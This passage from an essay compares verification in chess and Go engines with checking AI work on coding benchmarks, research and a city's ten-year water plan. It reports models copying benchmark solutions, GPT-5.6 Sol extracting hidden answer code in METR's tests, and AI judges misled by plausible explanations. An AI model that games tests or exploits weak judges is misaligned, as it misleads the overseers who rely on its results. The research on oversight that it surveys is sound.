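A better test would use positions in which a familiar engine move is wrong because one stone is in a different place. Players would choose moves unaided before and after studying with an engine, and a control group would study for the same time without one. Players who had only copied the move would tend to play it anyway.

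## Which features of the games made this work, and which open-ended tasks have them

All the methods above, from match results to puzzles for grandmasters, depend on features of chess and Go that much other work lacks. Programming has several of these features, because a programmer can run a program and see whether it works, but a policy plan has very few.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI systems can learn, lists five conditions under which training works best: people agree on what a good solution is, and a check takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks their real quality closely and ranks them from better to worse. A fast game between two engines comes close to meeting all five, but no quick check reliably tracks the quality of a single move in the middle of the game, so players needed the longer methods.

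### A result that does not depend on opinion

Every game ends with a result that follows from the rules, and most of the other methods depend on that result. Professionals chose engines by their results. Developers used results to train the networks and to fit the probabilities that an engine displays. When the attacking program captured KataGo's ring of stones, the capture proved KataGo wrong.

In other fields the result may come late or never. The essay's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which would take years to test. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a court that denies a suspect bail because it expects another crime. Nobody then finds out whether the suspect would have committed one.

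The players also agree on the objective, so they know what an engine's number should measure. Go players can have small disagreements, such as the one over scoring rules that the first attack on KataGo exploited, but they can settle them before the game starts. Two people who agree on all the facts of a bail case may still disagree about the right decision because they have different ideas of fairness.

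### When people write the rules for success

Programming seems to have both features, since a test either passes or fails. But people write the tests for each task, and two cases from 2026 show how much can go wrong.

SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. An AI system has to add a feature to an existing program, and hidden tests check the result. The best success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken.

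An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks. In the second, five software engineers examined each task, and this review found 249. In some tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a program could do everything asked and still fail. In others, the tests checked so little that an unfinished program could pass. The engineers named this second fault as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

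If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of the leading system's 80.3 per cent success rate, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

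OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February as a replacement for another faulty benchmark, but OpenAI has now withdrawn the recommendation. It explains that the original programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the AI system never sees. The rules of Go don't have this problem because they weren't written for one particular game.

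The other case concerns what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

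METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 even though the model's output stays the same. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows, and applying this definition takes judgement about how the task was meant to be done. The programs that attacked KataGo required no such judgement, because every move they played was legal and their only task was to win.

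### Replay and the list of legal moves

Players can recreate a disputed position exactly and play it out thousands of times with almost no effort. This lets them search longer and compare two moves, and a student can learn what makes a move good by changing one detail at a time. Programmers can usually do the same by restoring an earlier version of a program and running it again.

Research is much harder to replay than a chess game. Stockfish's testers play thousands of games to check one small change. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which 43 experts carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some from other experts and some from a language model. Reviewers who did not know the source of each idea judged the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that there were 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and that each took roughly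 100 hours to carry out. Carrying out each idea once therefore took about 4,400 hours of expert work.

The experiment also showed why it matters to carry out an idea before judging it. Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, and scored them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. The later scores were better informed but still opinions, because a research project doesn't have a final score as a game does.

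Games also have a complete list of legal moves in each position. An engine has to compare all of them to identify the best move, and it needs that move's value to measure how much worse a mistake is. Engines sometimes overlook a move, as Leela Zero did with Lee Sedol's wedge, but a person can go through the list and make the engine examine it. Nobody can list every possible program or policy, so a judge can know which of three plans is best without knowing whether a fourth would be much better.

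### Opponents and partly independent judges

In chess and Go, a player gains by exposing the opponent's mistakes. Software companies create a similar incentive when they pay outsiders to break into their products, and a successful break-in largely proves that the flaw exists. A reviewer of a research paper or a policy plan usually gains little by finding its worst flaw, and even a determined critic may have no way to prove that the flaw is real.

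Chess players can also compare engines whose errors are partly independent. For open-ended work, the automated judges are mostly language models, and these share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten such judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. The ten were five small models, each prompted in two ways. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their combined evidence is worth that of

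n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.206, so ten judges were worth about 3.5.

The stronger judges made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8 per cent, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent assumed in the earlier example of two chess engines with related errors.

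Using a wider range of judges helps only up to a point. Eleven strong and weak models supplied more independent evidence than the three leading ones, but their majority vote was right slightly less often, 91.5 per cent of the time instead of 93.3. Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised scoring models coincided. Shared training is one possible reason, but the study could not rule out others, including disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

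The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model used as a judge overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. It also underrated stronger models, much as Riis had feared Crafty would underrate the best champions.

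Another weakness of AI judges is that the explanation accompanying an answer can mislead them, whereas Stockfish evaluates only the position on the board. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges questions about images, each with a proposed answer. Adding a short, plausible justification reduced the average share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4 to 29.7 per cent.

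Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones. Generic text unrelated to the question did not make the judges more lenient, so the specific support for the answer probably mattered. The judges also accepted more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides most of the change in their judgments.

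The effect was weaker in the six commercial models. Four rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation, by 4 to 13 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. Every question in this experiment came with an image that the judge could check, but a policy plan is largely explanation, and the judge often has nothing comparable to check it against.

### Solved cases and harmless mistakes

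Endgame tables and exact solvers revealed errors that match results had not. Programming also has many small problems with known answers, and the essay on verification points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make later checking quick. But someone has to know the answer first. For a policy plan, someone can know it for the arithmetic and some of the engineering, but not for the choice between plans.

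Finally, a lost game does no damage outside the game, so engines could lose millions of games in training, and developers could give an attacker every chance to beat KataGo. Programmers can often test code safely too, by running it on an isolated machine. But if the code may be malicious and able to escape, people have to review it before running it.

The table compares chess and Go with software that has tests and with a policy plan.

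| Feature | What it supports | Games | Software with tests | Policy plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result that follows from rules | Choosing a judge, calibrating its numbers | Yes | Partly, since people write the tests | No |
| Undisputed objective | Reading the number | Yes | Often, for a narrow task | Rarely |
| Cheap, exact replay | Searching deeper, learning from the verdict | Yes | Usually | Only in a simulation |
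| Complete list of moves | Comparing a choice with every alternative | Yes | No | No |
| Opponent who gains from errors | Finding exploitable mistakes | Yes | In some security work | Sometimes, but no rule decides who is right |
| Partly independent judges | Getting a second opinion | Yes, but less than before 2021 | Partly | Partly, and AI judges share many errors |
| Solved cases | Measuring error rates | Some | Many small ones | Parts of the plan only |
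| Harmless mistakes | Testing and training on a large scale | Yes | Usually | No |

### A ten-year plan for a city's water

Suppose a city expects its reservoirs to run short and asks an AI system for a ten-year plan. The system recommends repairing leaking pipes, paying farmers to give up some of their water in dry years, and delaying the desalination plant that the city's engineers had expected to build immediately.

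The engineers think that delaying the plant is a mistake. Like the commentators who disliked move 37, they have either found a mistake or missed the plan's point. They have reason to write down their objections before reading the system's explanation, because a plausible explanation may change their minds even if it is wrong.

They next ask whether the system's record is good enough to justify trusting it over their own judgment. AlphaGo earned its reputation by winning 60 games within days. To tell a system whose plans succeed 80 per cent of the time from one whose plans succeed 70 per cent of the time, they would have to follow about 300 plans from each for ten years, and by then both systems would be long out of date.

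Even ten years might not be long enough to test the plan. If a severe drought has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, the chance of none in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Without one, the city would quite possibly have enough water even under a bad plan.

The city can check some of the system's shorter forecasts, such as next summer's demand or the cost of a repair. A good record on these would be useful, but as the awari programs showed, success with easier problems does not guarantee success with harder ones, such as deciding when to build the plant.

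The sequence of checks that worked for chess therefore fails at its second step, choosing a judge. The later steps can still reveal errors in the plan, but none can show that it is the right one.

#### Numbers and simulations

The system puts the chance of avoiding water rationing at 95 per cent. Stockfish's developers fitted their probabilities to more than two million games, but there is no comparable set of cities to fit this figure to. Avoiding rationing is also only a proxy for what residents want. A plan could do it by raising prices until poorer households cut their use, or by taking too much water from the river.

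The closest thing to a deeper search is a simulation. The engineers can run the plan through 10,000 possible decades of weather and may find, for example, that two dry years in a row would cause a shortage before the repairs are complete. If the simulated chance of rationing is 5 per cent, matching the system's estimate, the random error in this figure is only about 0.2 percentage points with that many runs.

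But every run assumes that the farmers will sell their water as agreed. If the chance of rationing rises to 40 per cent when half of them refuse, the overall risk depends on how likely that is. A 10 per cent chance of refusal gives

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

and a 30 per cent chance gives 15.5 per cent. More simulated weather can't show which is closer to the truth. As with the useless bishops in a fortress, the same error is present wherever the calculation stops.

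#### Second opinions and known cases

Other AI systems may make the same assumption about the farmers, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. The city would do better to include people with different knowledge, such as someone who has negotiated with farmers. If two judges disagree, the engineers can fix the number of farmers who sell and ask both judges again, much as Monroe and Chalmers removed a pawn. If the verdicts move closer together, the judges probably disagreed partly about how many farmers would sell.

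The engineers can use solved cases to check the system's calculations of pipe pressure and budget totals. They can also give it data from before an earlier drought and ask it to plan for the years that followed. They know what happened under the plan the city adopted, but not what would have happened under the system's plan. The system may also have read about the drought during training.

#### Attacking the plan

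The city could reward a second AI system for each flaw it finds in the plan. If that system points out that the plan counts the same savings twice, anyone can confirm it. If it predicts that farmers will refuse to sell in the third dry year, the city has to decide whether to believe it. A debate between the two systems would leave the city with the same decision, because neither system can play out that year to show what the farmers would do.

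Consistency checks are more useful because they don't require knowing the outcome. The chance of rationing within ten years can't be lower than the chance within five, and more rain should not increase either. Fluri and colleagues used similar rules to show that language models' forecasts of sports records contradicted one another. The city would have good reason to reject the system's figures if they failed such a check, but passing would not show that the plan is good.

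The engineers can still change the system's assumptions to learn what its recommendation depends on. They might find, for example, that it recommends building the plant at once if the farmers' price doubles. But they have no later cases with known answers on which to test what they have learned.

They can make one part of the plan more like a game by trying the contracts with a few farmers for a season before deciding about the plant. The result would come within a year, and a failure would do little harm. But the trial tests only the part of the plan that can fail early and safely, and farmers who sell in a mild year may still refuse in a severe drought.

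If the city does run out of water in year seven, the cause may be unclear. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes an expensive project that needs all 100 of its workers to do their part correctly. When it fails, a worker who built one component can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that component was to blame. In the city, the cause might be the plan, how officials carried it out or an exceptional drought. A chess player, by contrast, could return to the position before a suspected mistake and try another move.

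### Is checking easier than producing?

People may be able to supervise this work if checking it is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is generally easier. He was writing about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If he is right, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI system producing the work, and checking can keep pace with production for some time.

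One of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, and reviewing it may take four people three hours each. Yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77 per cent of decisions. They would have agreed on 62.5 per cent if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, and agreement does not show that the committees were right. He also cites better evidence from an experiment in which an AI assistant helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found alone, although the assistant was not better than people at the task.

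Leike also cites sports and games, where he says spectators can see who is ahead without being able to play well. In chess, he says, they can look at material and position, though he admits that position can be hard to judge well. Anyone can see who won a game, but judging the moves during play is much harder. In the game with move 37, professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, and today's chess spectators rely on an evaluation bar.

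John Wentworth takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). The title refers to Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate. Wentworth believes that most goods in his house have flaws that make his life worse and would be worth paying to fix. He thinks manufacturers have no reason to fix them because buyers don't notice them. He expects work delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

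Readers objected that a buyer has to choose well with little effort, and that a purchase can be worthwhile even if an expert could improve it. One reader said that when he learned more about popular products, he usually found clever ideas he had missed. He also thought that a sensible supervisor would give AI systems tasks that are easy to check.

#### Checking a flaw and checking that there are none

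Leike's argument draws on complexity theory, where most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. This belief applies only to problems with easily checked solutions, and a commenter on Wentworth's post argues that most real problems are not like that. For example, a shopper can't write down a test that identifies the best refrigerator for their own long-term needs.

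Judging a chess move often isn't like that either. To prove that a move wins, a player needs an answer to every reply, and there are usually far too many to check. But one refutation may be enough to prove that a move loses, if it leads quickly to a position that anyone can judge. Once someone had suggested the reply at L10 to Lee Sedol's wedge, professionals could check it in this way.

Leike's position is therefore strongest when a judge only has to confirm a flaw that an assistant has found, such as the double-counted savings in the water plan. The games are weaker evidence that a judge can review a piece of work and conclude that it has no serious flaws.

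KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones is good evidence for Wentworth's view. An amateur could understand the error, yet nobody is known to have exploited it for three years. Leike himself mentions the Go exploits as a warning that work designed to mislead a judge may be much harder to check.

But professionals still seem to have learned better openings from engines during those years. A judge with an unnoticed flaw can be much better than no judge if most decisions don't involve the flaw and a bad decision loses only a game. Relying on such a judge is riskier for a city that makes one decision about its water.

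#### When mistakes can be corrected

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a version of Wentworth's argument that does not require an AI system to deceive anyone deliberately. They argue that when a task has no clear standard of success and people misjudge it in consistent ways, training an AI system for human approval will tend to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, is another of the three who proposed debate.

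Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields eventually correct such errors. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that an overall conclusion can be wrong even if each piece of evidence is sound, because people may treat findings that share an assumption as independent.

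Leike has since acknowledged part of this problem. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that today's methods rely on people being able to read and understand what AI systems produce. Once people can't, he says, improving them would be like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards, but he reports little progress.

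He is still optimistic, because he thinks people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read. They can also choose research questions where progress can be scored. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 supports the second point. AI agents looked for ways to train models out of faults such as deception, and their methods improved scores on safety tests more than experienced researchers' ideas did. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did well in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. The audit is a useful second check, though it too measures only a proxy for safe behaviour in real use.

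In a reply to Leike's essay, Jacob Pfau, who also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, argued that the difficult judgements can't be separated from the rest of the work. An AI researcher writing a program decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. If many copies of one model do the research, they may all make the same poor choices. Games are easier to review because a game record contains every decision the players made, and a reviewer can check each one, whereas a research report doesn't list the plots its author never thought of making.

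Researchers could at least measure how well assisted judges do on open-ended work. Leike suggested in 2022 that they deliberately change an AI system's answers and count how many of the changes the judges notice. The city could have an engineer insert 20 errors into copies of the water plan. If reviewers found 12 without an AI assistant and 18 with one, that would be good evidence that the assistant helps. But the engineer can insert only errors that someone has thought of. Before 2022, for example, nobody would have thought to test KataGo with a ring of stones.
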